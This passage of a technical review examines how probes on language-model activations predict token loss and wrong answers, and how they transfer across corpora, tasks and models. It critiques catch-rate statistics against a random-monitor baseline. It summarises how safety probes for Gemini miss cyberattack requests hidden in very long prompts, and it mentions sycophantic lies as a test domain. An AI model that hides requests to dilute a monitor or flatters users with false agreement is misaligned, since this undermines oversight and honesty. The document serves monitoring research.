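A further test is to start training on C4 from the WikiText probe's weights. If the original training procedure was failing to find a good direction, the probe should stay close to its starting direction and keep its score of about 0.19. If it moves away and its score falls while its fit to the C4 labels improves, then fitting those labels leads to a worse direction.

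One could also relabel the tokens by sorting them into narrow bands of confidence and giving the label 1 to the half of each band with the higher losses. The labels would then be balanced, confidence would no longer predict them, and extreme losses would not matter because only the order within a band would count. If probes fitted on C4 then worked, noise in the text would not have been the main problem. If they still failed, fitting the probe directly to ranked residuals would test whether any yes-or-no label is too crude.

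Carmichael's published code runs the cross-corpus comparison as part of each model's standard evaluation and saves it in that model's result file, so none of this requires new data.

### Other probes that lose accuracy on new text

Other kinds of probe usually have the opposite problem, working on the corpus they were trained on but failing elsewhere. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tried to predict a writer's proficiency in a foreign language from the activations of seven embedding models, which turn a text into a vector. The 6,049 essays came from nine corpora in seven languages and were graded on the European scale from A1 (beginner) upwards. They measured agreement with the grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match and penalises large misses more than small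 ones.

The probes averaged 0.587 when the training and test essays came from the same mix of corpora, and 0.379 when the probes were tested on a corpus left entirely out of training. A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length scored 0.446 on the same mix and 0.336 on held-out corpora. The probes' advantage over the baseline therefore shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features that correlate with proficiency in a particular corpus, such as the essay topic, the language and the grading method. Choosing the probe with the best score on familiar essays would have missed the one that did best on held-out essays. A small neural network on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored highest on the familiar mix, at 0.740, but fell to 0.473 on held-out essays. A linear regression on E5-Large, which has only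 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 0.640 to 0.520, the best held-out result in the study.

Similar overfitting could explain part of the drop for Mistral 7B from 0.313 on WikiText to 0.155 on C4. It is a poor explanation for the C4 probe's −0.010, because that probe was tested on the kind of text it was fitted on. The two studies also use different labels. Token loss is defined the same way in every corpus, but graders in different countries may mean different things by the same level, so some of the drop in the proficiency study may come from the grades.

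Changing the length of the text can reduce a probe's accuracy even more. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then hid such requests in prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.69% of the requests in short prompts and 99.13% of those in long ones. A probe that learned how much weight to give each token missed 9.98% and 87.88%, respectively.

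Averaging scores over the whole prompt explains much of the linear probe's failure. Suppose the probe scores each of an attack's 100 tokens 9 and every harmless token −1, and flags a prompt when the average is above 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens the average is 4, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is about −0.999. The probe's direction still separates attack tokens from harmless ones, but the harmless tokens now outweigh the attack in the average. Kramár and colleagues also tried the same kind of linear probe using the highest value of a running average over recent tokens. It missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, but flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts, up from 0.5%.

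Training the more elaborate probe on long prompts cut its miss rate on them to 1.34%, but took 22 times the resources. A design that used the highest score in a short moving window had a 3.03% miss rate on long prompts after training only on short ones, with false alarms on 1.23% of harmless long prompts. Most of the problem could be fixed without new training text. Averaging can't have worsened Carmichael's C4 scores in this way, because he scored each token separately.

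Kramár and colleagues found that probes need varied training data, as well as a suitable design, to generalise broadly, whereas Carmichael concludes from the C4 results that clean text matters. These conclusions seem to conflict, but the difference may lie in where the labels come from. Kramár and colleagues label whether a prompt asks for help with an attack, which doesn't depend on how messy the surrounding text is, so variety can be added without making the labels worse. Carmichael computes his labels from the losses on the text, so messier text makes them less clean.

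If so, a quality probe might also benefit from varied text, provided its labels were more robust. The Gemini probes' training data included harmless security questions that looked like attacks, so the probes had to learn more than the topic. The equivalent for a quality probe would be pairs of tokens, one with a low loss and one with a high loss, that came from the same web page and that the model predicted with equal confidence.

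## What a Wikipedia-fitted probe catches in question answering

A frozen probe predicts token loss on both Wikipedia and web text, but in question answering it has to detect whether a whole answer is wrong. Carmichael tested this in three instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests), Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. In most cases the probe caught between 10.9% and 13.4% of the model's errors without confidence also flagging them, but a monitor that flagged answers at random could catch about as many.

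### How the test works

Each model had its own probe, which was fitted on WikiText-103 and left unchanged. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, MedQA and TruthfulQA. Each SQuAD 2.0 question is about a supplied passage, which doesn't always contain the answer. MedQA has four-option questions from US medical licensing exams. TruthfulQA has questions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, that invite a common misconception.

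The model answered each question by greedy decoding, always taking the most likely next token. Carmichael then averaged the probe's score over the generated tokens, and did the same with confidence. At a flag rate of 20%, each monitor flags the fifth of the questions that it scores worst. An exclusive catch is a wrong answer that the probe flags and confidence doesn't, and the catch rate is the share of all wrong answers that are exclusive catches.

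Greedy decoding removes what the probe was fitted to predict, which is the part of the loss that the model's confidence doesn't explain. In WikiText, a human author chose the next token, so the loss can be high even when the model is confident. In a greedy answer, the next token is always the model's most probable one, so its loss is −ln c, where c is the confidence. At a confidence of 0.60, for example, the loss is always 0.51.

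The probe can work in question answering only if the model's answers go wrong in the same places where it would have given a low probability to the next word of a human text. That is plausible after "The capital of Australia is", where a model that puts most of its probability on "Sydney" would answer wrongly and also give a low probability to "Canberra", the word an encyclopedia would use. It is less plausible where a sentence could continue in many acceptable ways, because the model's answer can then be correct even if it gave a low probability to the word a human wrote.

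Averaging over tokens can also weaken the confidence baseline. Suppose a model answers a MedQA question with the letter of an option and then copies out the option's text. The letter determines the answer, and the copied tokens have a confidence close to 1. If the letter has a confidence of 0.50 and each of four copied tokens has 1.00, the average is 0.90. An answer consisting only of a letter with a confidence of 0.85 would be flagged first, although its letter has much higher confidence. Using the letter's confidence alone might therefore find more errors, including some that only the probe catches now.

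### The nine results

The exclusive catch rates at a 20% flag rate were:

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | MedQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 10.9% | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 11.0% | 11.2% | 10.9% |
| Phi-3 Mini Instruct | 6.6% | 4.1% | 13.1% |

Carmichael attributes Phi-3's two low results to an interaction between the model and the task, since its probe does well on WikiText and TruthfulQA. This describes the results more than it explains them. Phi-3 also narrowly had the best frozen-probe score on C4, so good results on two kinds of text did not predict the probe's poor results on two of the three tasks.

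He takes the similar rates in the other seven cases as evidence that the probe picks up the same signal in reading comprehension, medicine and general knowledge, but the rates would also be similar if the probe picked up no signal.

### What a random monitor would catch

Suppose that a monitor flags a share f of the questions at random. It then flags, on average, the same share of the errors that confidence missed. If confidence catches a share R of all errors (its recall), the random monitor's exclusive catch rate is

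chance = f × (1 − R).

For language modelling in GPT-2 124M, Carmichael counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median. At a 20% flag rate, the errors that the probe caught and confidence missed made up 14.4% of all errors. He calculated that random flagging would have caught 13.0%, which is 1.4 percentage points less and implies that confidence caught 35% of the errors.

The same calculation can be applied to Qwen's MedQA result, the highest of the nine. Qwen got about 40% of the questions wrong, so 1,000 questions would give 400 errors, and each monitor would flag 200 questions. Let p be confidence's precision, the share of its flagged answers that are wrong. Confidence then catches 200p of the 400 errors, its recall is p/2, and

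chance = 0.2 × (1 − p/2).

The reported 13.4% beats chance only if p, the share of confidence-flagged answers that are wrong, is above 0.66. If confidence were useless, p would equal the overall error rate of 0.40 and chance would be 16%. If every answer it flagged were wrong, chance would be 10%. At p = 0.66, confidence catches 132 of the 400 errors and misses 268. A random monitor would flag a fifth of the missed errors, or about 54, the same as the probe's 13.4%.

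Confidence could well reach a precision of 0.66. If its scores for right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, that would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.71, which is good but not exceptional. Carmichael reports that confidence is more precise than the probe at every flag rate, but this doesn't determine p. He publishes the result files behind his figures, where a reader could look for p and the error rate for each task.

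Even a favourable p might not show that the probe beats chance, because the number of errors a random monitor catches varies. With 268 missed errors, that number would have a standard deviation of about 6.5, or 1.6 percentage points. On 1,000 questions, the probe's result would be two standard deviations above chance only if p were about 0.95.

Some of the other results can be judged without knowing p, because confidence can't catch more errors than the number of questions it flags. Mistral's 11.2% on MedQA beats chance only if confidence catches more than 44% of the errors while flagging 20% of the questions, which is impossible if Mistral gets more than about 45% of the questions wrong, even if every flag is correct. For Phi-3's 4.1% to beat chance, confidence would have to catch almost 80% of its errors, and Phi-3 would have to answer about three-quarters of the questions correctly. Qwen,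 with nearly twice as many parameters, answered 60% correctly, so Phi-3's probe almost certainly caught fewer errors on its own than random flagging would have.

### A share of which errors?

Carmichael's code repository gives the rates as shares of all errors, but the release note for an early draft, *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (2026), describes the 13.4% in one sentence as both a share of "confidently wrong answers" and about one in seven of all the model's mistakes. The abstract of the revised study mentions one in eight confident errors that confidence monitoring misses.

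These descriptions can't all be right. At a 20% flag rate, a random monitor catches 20% of the errors that confidence misses, whatever the task or error rate, so a probe that caught only 13.4% of them would be worse than random. The repository's wording, which makes 13.4% a share of all errors, fits the definition and is more favourable to the probe, because that share can be at or above chance.

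Calling the remaining errors "confident" is also misleading. With 400 errors and 200 flags, flagging the least confident fifth of answers misses at least 200 errors, even if every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one. Many of the missed errors could therefore have low confidence, but any that the probe flags still count as caught only by the probe.

### Collapsed models catch almost as much

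The exclusive catch rate is also a poor indicator of whether a model has a readable signal. On language modelling, the probes of the collapsed models Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B still caught 11.6% and 12.0% of errors exclusively at a 20% flag rate, not far below the rates for models with a clear signal.

The last row of the table below gives the lowest and highest rates that a random monitor could reach. The lowest rate assumes that every token flagged by confidence is an error, and the highest assumes that confidence is no better than random.

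| Model | ρ_partial | 5% flagged | 10% flagged | 20% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 7.3% | 11.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 6.1% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.214 | 6.3% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | 5.9% | 9.7% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 3.8% | 8.4% | 11.6% |
| Random monitor | | 4.5–4.75% | 8–9% | 12–16% |

Half of all tokens count as errors here, so a confidence monitor that flags 20% of tokens can catch at most 40% of the errors. A random monitor with the same flag rate would then catch at least 12% of all errors (0.2 × 0.6) without confidence also catching them. For the two Llama models, the share that only the probe catches is at or just below that minimum.

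At a 20% flag rate, the models' catch rates converge on 12–15%, which is in the range that random flagging would produce. The first version of the study called this a ceiling set by the structure of the errors, but a perfect probe that used all its flags on errors that confidence missed would catch 40%.

The probe does better at lower flag rates. With 5% of tokens flagged, it catches more on Mistral and both Qwen models than a random monitor could under any assumption in which confidence is no worse than random. This fits the positive partial correlations on WikiText and suggests that the probe's information is concentrated in its highest scores. However, the probe also beats chance on Llama 3.1 8B at 5%, so the catch rate doesn't cleanly separate collapsed models from the others even at this flag rate.

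The question-answering results at a 10% flag rate are more mixed. The probe caught 9.4% on MedQA for Qwen and 9.7% on SQuAD for Mistral, both above 9%, the most a random monitor can reach. Four of the other results were between 5.0% and 6.7%, two were just under 8%, and Phi-3's result on MedQA was 1.0%. The two best of nine results will look good partly by luck, and they exceed 9% by less than a percentage point. They are still the best evidence in the test that the probe provides some information on a new task.

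### Whether non-overlap is enough

Carmichael says the catch rates show non-overlap with confidence. He doesn't claim a margin over chance on these tasks, and he leaves a baseline for each task to later work. This fairly describes what he measured, but even a random monitor, which would be useless in practice, overlaps very little with confidence.

A better defence of the probe is that comparing it with a random monitor is slightly unfair. In the MedQA example, about 40 of the random monitor's 200 flags fall on questions that confidence also flags, which leaves 160 for other questions. A probe that finds hard questions will overlap more with confidence, because confidence flags hard questions too. The probe therefore has fewer chances to make an exclusive catch.

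Suppose that p is 0.66, so that 268 (33.5%) of the 800 questions that confidence leaves unflagged are errors, and that the probe catches 54 of them. If the probe shares 90 flags with confidence, it has 110 flags of its own, and 49% of those are correct. This is well above 33.5%, so the probe would be informative even though its catch rate equals chance. If it shares only 40 flags, it has 160 of its own, about 34% of them are correct, and the probe adds nothing. The catch rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the number of flags that the probe and confidence share.

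This defence might even apply to Phi-3's result on MedQA. If confidence also flagged nearly all the answers that the probe flagged, the probe could have been accurate but redundant. Otherwise, it was mostly flagging correct answers.

Running both monitors in the first case flags 310 questions instead of 200. A user could also reach 310 with confidence alone, by flagging the 110 next least confident answers. If half of those were wrong, this would catch 55 more errors, one more than adding the probe does, without any access to the model's activations. A fair test would therefore compare the two monitors together against confidence alone at the same total number of flags.

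One could also fit a small model that uses average confidence to predict whether an answer is wrong, then add the probe's score as a second input and check whether the predictions improve on new questions. This requires some graded answers, but only to fit the weights on the two scores. The probe would stay frozen, so this would still test transfer. Answer length should also be an input, since both scores are averages over answers of different lengths.

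### Fluent falsehoods

TruthfulQA is a more direct test because it contains many questions on which a model may be confident and wrong. Carmichael took only the high-confidence answers and measured how well the probe's score picked out the false ones. The AUROC was 0.499 for Qwen, 0.568 for Mistral and 0.556 for Phi-3, all close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The two higher values are too low to be useful, though they might reflect a weak signal rather than chance. With 200 true and 200 false answers, for example, the standard error would be about 0.03.

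The failure makes sense because the probe was fitted to predict unexpectedly high loss. If thousands of web pages repeat that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, a model trained on them learns to predict that statement. Its loss on the statement is then not unexpectedly high, so the probe would not be expected to give it a high score. Carmichael accepts this as a limit of the method, since the failure appears in all three models.

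Qwen's probe had an exclusive catch rate of 12.7% on TruthfulQA, its second-best result, yet it couldn't tell true from false among Qwen's confident answers. The two measurements may cover somewhat different answers, because an answer outside the least confident fifth isn't necessarily a confident one. The 12.7% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of confident falsehoods that the probe can detect.

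Transfer to question answering is therefore much less supported than transfer to web text. On C4, the frozen probes kept a positive partial correlation with token loss. The equivalent for question answering would be a partial correlation between the probe's average score and whether the answer is wrong, with average confidence held fixed. An exclusive catch rate is a poor substitute for this. The question-answering results are compatible with a weak signal that carries over to some combinations of model and task, but most of them are also compatible with no signal. A more natural way to detect false answers is to fit the probe on answers graded as right or wrong, although such a probe may depend on the questions it was fitted on.

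## How far probes fitted on correct and incorrect answers carry to new tasks

To detect wrong answers, most researchers fit probes on answers marked correct or incorrect instead of on token loss. These probes often transfer between sets of factual questions or between sets of maths problems, but less reliably between different kinds of task. Few of the experiments compare the probes with the model's output probabilities, and in those that do, the probabilities often work as well as the probes.

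### Where the probe reads

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia with "The capital is Sydney, a large port city." A probe can read the activations at the end of the question, at the answer token "Sydney" or at the last token of the reply. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared these positions in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the answer token and 0.71 at the last token. On maths problems, the figures were 0.72, 0.92 and 0.74. Probing the answer token requires finding it first, which Orgad and colleagues did with another language model.

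A probe applied at the end of the question runs before the model has answered, so it gives the same score whether the model then answers "Sydney" or "Canberra". That score can therefore reflect only how likely the model is to get the question right, which is close to the question's difficulty for that model. At the answer token, the score can also depend on the answer itself.

An early reading also works less well when the model reasons at length, because much of what determines the answer has not been generated yet. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe read before generation scored only 0.64 at predicting whether a majority vote over five answers from GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort would be right. A small neural network scored 0.76.

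The best layer to probe also varies by task. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that directions separating true from false statements emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that instructions in the prompt change these directions. The layer where a probe works best on factual tasks may therefore be a poor one for reasoning tasks.

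### Scores on familiar and new questions

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the end of the question in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for TriviaQA questions that a model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and used the difference as the probe's direction. They then applied it unchanged to five other sets of questions. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the text of the TriviaQA questions, without access to the model's activations. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were:

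| Test questions | Probe | Question-text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used for fitting) | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The text classifier was slightly ahead of the probe on TriviaQA, but its performance fell much more on most of the new questions. The activations therefore contain information about the model's chances of answering correctly that carries over better than a question's wording does. On simple sums, though, the confidence that Llama 3.3 70B stated as a percentage did better than the probe (0.913 against 0.835).

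Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along different directions, because the probe performs close to chance on GSM8K. But the same probe scored 0.83 on simple sums, so arithmetic itself can't be the obstacle. Probes fitted on GSM8K did reasonably well there, so the activations at the end of the question do contain information about correctness on GSM8K.

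The TriviaQA probe may mostly read how familiar the names in a question are. Among Mistral 7B's correct birth years, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Familiarity would help with cities and people, but a GSM8K problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends has no obscure names. This is a guess, and it would have to include familiar numbers to explain the results on sums.

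Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, read activations much later. They split a model's reasoning at words such as "wait", which usually begin another attempt, and read the last layer at the end of each piece that contained an answer. Their probe, a small neural network that often reduced to a linear one, predicts whether that intermediate answer is right. The AUROCs for R1-Distill-Llama-8B were:

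| Fitted on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| The test dataset itself | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

MATH and AIME contain harder maths problems than GSM8K, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles. Probes fitted on GSM8K or MATH worked nearly as well on the other. The probe fitted on KnowLogic did fairly well on maths by AUROC, and on AIME it slightly beat the probe fitted there, although Zhang and colleagues call transfer from logic to maths unstable. The AIME result is uncertain because the test had only 30 problems, which produced 323 intermediate answers.

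Calibration transferred less well. The MATH probe's predicted probabilities were off by an average of 0.04 on GSM8K and 0.28 on AIME. One likely reason is that about 77% of the intermediate answers were right on MATH, against 35% on AIME, so a probe fitted on MATH overestimates how often AIME answers are right. Zhang and colleagues use their probe to stop the reasoning once the predicted probability of a right answer is high enough. A threshold chosen on MATH would probably stop the reasoning too early on AIME, even though the probe still ranks the answers fairly well.

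*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) also found good transfer within maths. A probe fitted on either GSM8K or OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, helped a model decide which problems to abandon in the other dataset, and outperformed every baseline tested.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, M R Bhandari and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the probe from learning shortcuts such as the length of an answer. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was accurate. A right answer followed by "True" and a wrong answer followed by "False" both get the label 1, and the other two combinations get 0. All four are equally common, so neither the answer alone nor the added word alone predicts the label. They trained these probes on TriviaQA, as well as ordinary probes that read the end of the answer and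 predict whether it is right. They then tested on two new datasets, HaluEval and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things.

| Model | Labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Balanced | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Balanced | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Balanced | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
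| Qwen 2.5 3B | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The balanced labels gave better results in five of the six transfers, but they don't rule out shortcuts as fully as Bhandari and colleagues claim. If 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong, a probe that outputs 1 for a short answer with "True" or a long answer with "False" will be correct 70% of the time, using only length and the added word. A linear probe can't combine the two cues like this unless the activations already combine them, but the probes in the table are neural networks, which can. The linear results are therefore cleaner evidence. In Gemma, the best linear probe reached 0.71 on TriviaQA, 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 on PopQA.

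The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so some of the gain may come from the difference in token position. Bhandari and colleagues leave a comparison at the same token to later work.

### Fitting on disagreement instead of error

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear probe without using graded answers. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the entropy over the groups, called semantic entropy. If six answers name Sydney and four name Canberra, the semantic entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or 0.67. If all ten name the same city, it is 0. They then fitted the probe to predict from a single answer whether the semantic entropy was high or low.

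They used the entropy probe to detect wrong answers and compared it with a probe fitted on correctness. On the datasets used for fitting, the average difference in AUROC was small, ranging from 0.020 in favour of the correctness probe to 0.028 in favour of the entropy probe across six combinations of model and answer length. On other datasets, the entropy probe had the higher AUROC in all six combinations, by 0.022 to 0.105.

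Kossen and colleagues describe their split of the datasets in two ways, and the difficulty of this test depends on which they used. They write in the text that they fit on one dataset and test on the rest, but in a figure caption that they fit on all but one and test on the one left out. The first split is harder for a correctness probe, because a probe fitted on a single dataset can more easily learn that dataset's peculiarities.

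Entropy probes can also take shortcuts, such as relying on the type of question. BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, has many yes-no questions, and ten answers to such a question can differ in only a few ways. Kossen and colleagues think this explains why a probe predicted semantic entropy on BioASQ very well even from early layers of Llama 2 7B. But they also have evidence that the probe responds to more than the question type. When they gave the model TriviaQA questions along with a passage containing the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, though it hadn't been trained on any questions with passages.

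A probe fitted on semantic entropy, however, learns to treat a consistent error as safe, because a model that wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten has a semantic entropy of 0. Correctness probes don't find such errors easily either. On TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues fitted probes to recognise different patterns across 30 sampled answers. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those on which the model mostly repeated one wrong answer. Much of what a correctness probe detects may therefore be uncertainty, which would help explain why a probe fitted directly on uncertainty transfers better.

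### Whether output probabilities do as well

If uncertainty is what carries over, it may be measurable from the output probabilities without fitting a probe. Orgad and colleagues tested this by applying frozen probes across ten datasets, from trivia to film-review sentiment. To allow for reversed directions, they replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value, so even a useless probe would score at least 0.5. The fact that most transferred scores were above 0.5 is therefore little evidence of transfer.

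Orgad and colleagues' comparison with output scores is more informative. The strongest baseline took the lowest output score among the tokens of the exact answer. For Mistral on TriviaQA, it reached 0.75, against 0.85 for a probe fitted on that dataset. On new datasets, however, the probes rarely beat this baseline, even though the researchers had chosen the token and layer that worked best on each target dataset. A truly frozen probe wouldn't have that advantage. Most of the exceptions were transfers between tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA and questions about film roles.

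Whether a probe outperforms the model's own output can depend on how the output is scored. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested a direction estimated from 50 labelled questions on multiple-choice questions in 12 models. Across three knowledge benchmarks, the direction was 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points less accurate than the best baseline that used the probabilities of the option letters, in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark. But it beat cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities of the answer texts, in 34 of the 36. A comparison with cloze scoring alone would have suggested that the activations contained knowledge that the output lacked.

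Moreno Cencerrado, Zhang, Bhandari and their respective colleagues do not compare their probes with output probabilities in their main results. Their experiments therefore show that a frozen probe can predict correctness on new questions, but not that it adds information beyond the model's output probabilities. The comparison would have been easy in each case. By the end of the question, the model has already computed a distribution over the first answer token. Zhang and colleagues read the last layer, from which the model computes its output probabilities. Bhandari and colleagues could have used the probabilities that the model gave to "True" and "False".

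Sadeghi and Becker compared their end-of-question probe with the entropy of the first answer token. Over all questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.15 higher than the entropy's in Llama, 0.11 higher in Gemma, and about the same in Qwen. But the probe did better only when they included questions that the model declined to answer. This may be because a model about to say "I don't know" can assign its first token a probability near 1, so the entropy is low even though the reply counts as wrong.

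Part of the apparent transfer may come from probes detecting refusals, which a reader can see without a probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and these replies got the lowest probe scores of all. On PopQA, the models often asked for clarification instead of answering, and Bhandari and colleagues' automatic grading marked these replies as wrong. Orgad and colleagues, by contrast, excluded refusals.

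On new tasks, the probe of Kossen and colleagues did better than a correctness probe and took only slightly more compute to run. It did worse than methods that sample ten more answers, including semantic entropy itself, so its only advantage over them is that it takes less compute. Sampling is the better choice for users who have enough compute.

### One direction, several directions or shortcuts

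Researchers have disagreed about what these failures mean since at least 2023, when the hallucination probes in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* didn't transfer between tasks. Each probe might have learned the peculiarities of its dataset, in which case training on many tasks could uncover a general signal, or there might be no general signal.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that the signals separating correct from incorrect answers differ between tasks. Their linear classifiers for different tasks had little in common, and when they forced each classifier to use few activations, the sets it used hardly overlapped. Mixing tasks in training didn't help.

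The angle between two probes is weak evidence, however. Suppose that two activations always rise and fall together. The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and use different activations, but they give every token nearly the same score. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore used a measure that takes the activations into account:

r = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

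Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. Across pairs of datasets, it explained 98% of the variation in transferred AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The close fit is expected because the probes fitted on each dataset were nearly perfect there, and any probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of a nearly perfect probe must also do well. But the result still weakens the argument from orthogonal weights.

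Azizian and colleagues also found that activations form separate clusters for each task. This can make a probe's threshold fail on a new task even when its direction still separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, if right and wrong answers score 2 and 1 in one task and 12 and 11 in another, the AUROC is perfect within each task, but a threshold that works in the first marks every answer in the second as right.

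This may explain part of the difference between models in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which measured how much more accurate a probe was than always guessing the more common label. On new datasets, the probes for a Llama model kept 81% of that margin, while those for Gemma and Qwen were less accurate on average than always guessing. AUROC would show how much of the failure came from a shifted threshold.

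Ying and colleagues favour the view that models have both general and domain-specific directions for truth. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes for true and false statements transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. One probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them, including sycophancy. Ying and colleagues conclude from this that general directions exist.

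The joint training doesn't support a conclusion that strong. If one activation separates true from false in task A and another does so in task B, a probe can work on both by adding the two task-specific signals, yet be useless for task C. Testing on a kind of task left out of training avoids this problem. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on many datasets and tested them this way. Its simplest probe beat both baselines, one of them based on output probability, on seven of eight test datasets. This is probably the best evidence for a general signal, and it favours varied training data over a single source such as TriviaQA.

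Other evidence suggests that probes partly carry over between tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a related target, whether inserting a hidden state from written-out reasoning into a run without reasoning makes the model answer correctly. Across 25 tasks, 587 of 600 transfers were better than chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC averaged 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types.

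Probes that rely on shortcuts can produce any of these patterns, including successful transfer. The most obvious shortcut is problem difficulty, and *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) notes that few studies of correctness probes control for it. Length is another. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted whether code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.657, although the probe did better, at 0.881.

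A probe can still rely on other cues when it compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe on early reasoning picked the right answer in 71% of 237 such comparisons. In most pairs, the model committed to an answer earlier when it was wrong. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. A simple classifier that counted words in the same stretch of text picked the right answer in 76% of all the pairs.

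*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) similarly found that ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on generated answers. It adds that crude automatic grading can create a false signal that persists when probes are tested on new datasets. For example, a grader that wrongly rejects long answers will do so in every dataset, so a probe that reads length will seem to detect errors in all of them.

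The same study included a task without such cues. An ant moves around a grid, and a candidate answer gives its final position. Each wrong candidate is the correct endpoint of some other path, so the candidate alone doesn't show whether it is correct. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's output 0.59, which suggests that activations can contain information about correctness that the output lacks. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.54. Even a fully general correctness probe would therefore have little to detect on tasks where the model can't work out at least part of the answer.

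## Refitting the probe across architectures and pretraining corpora

A refitted probe can work in a new model only if that model has a signal to read. Carmichael ran his whole procedure from scratch in 26 models from seven families. Most of the models had a readable signal of similar strength, but five scored about 0.10, below his detection floor of 0.15. He attributes this large difference to architecture, but the evidence for that cause is much weaker than the evidence for the difference itself.

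### Scores in different families

The table gives each model's score on WikiText-103.

| Model | Parameters | ρ_partial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (four sizes) | 124M to 1.5B | 0.29 to 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B to 32B | 0.21 to 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 7B | 0.313 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.8B | 0.300 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2B | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3B | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 0.093 |

The table omits Gemma 3, because part of its 1B model's score comes from the geometry of its activations.

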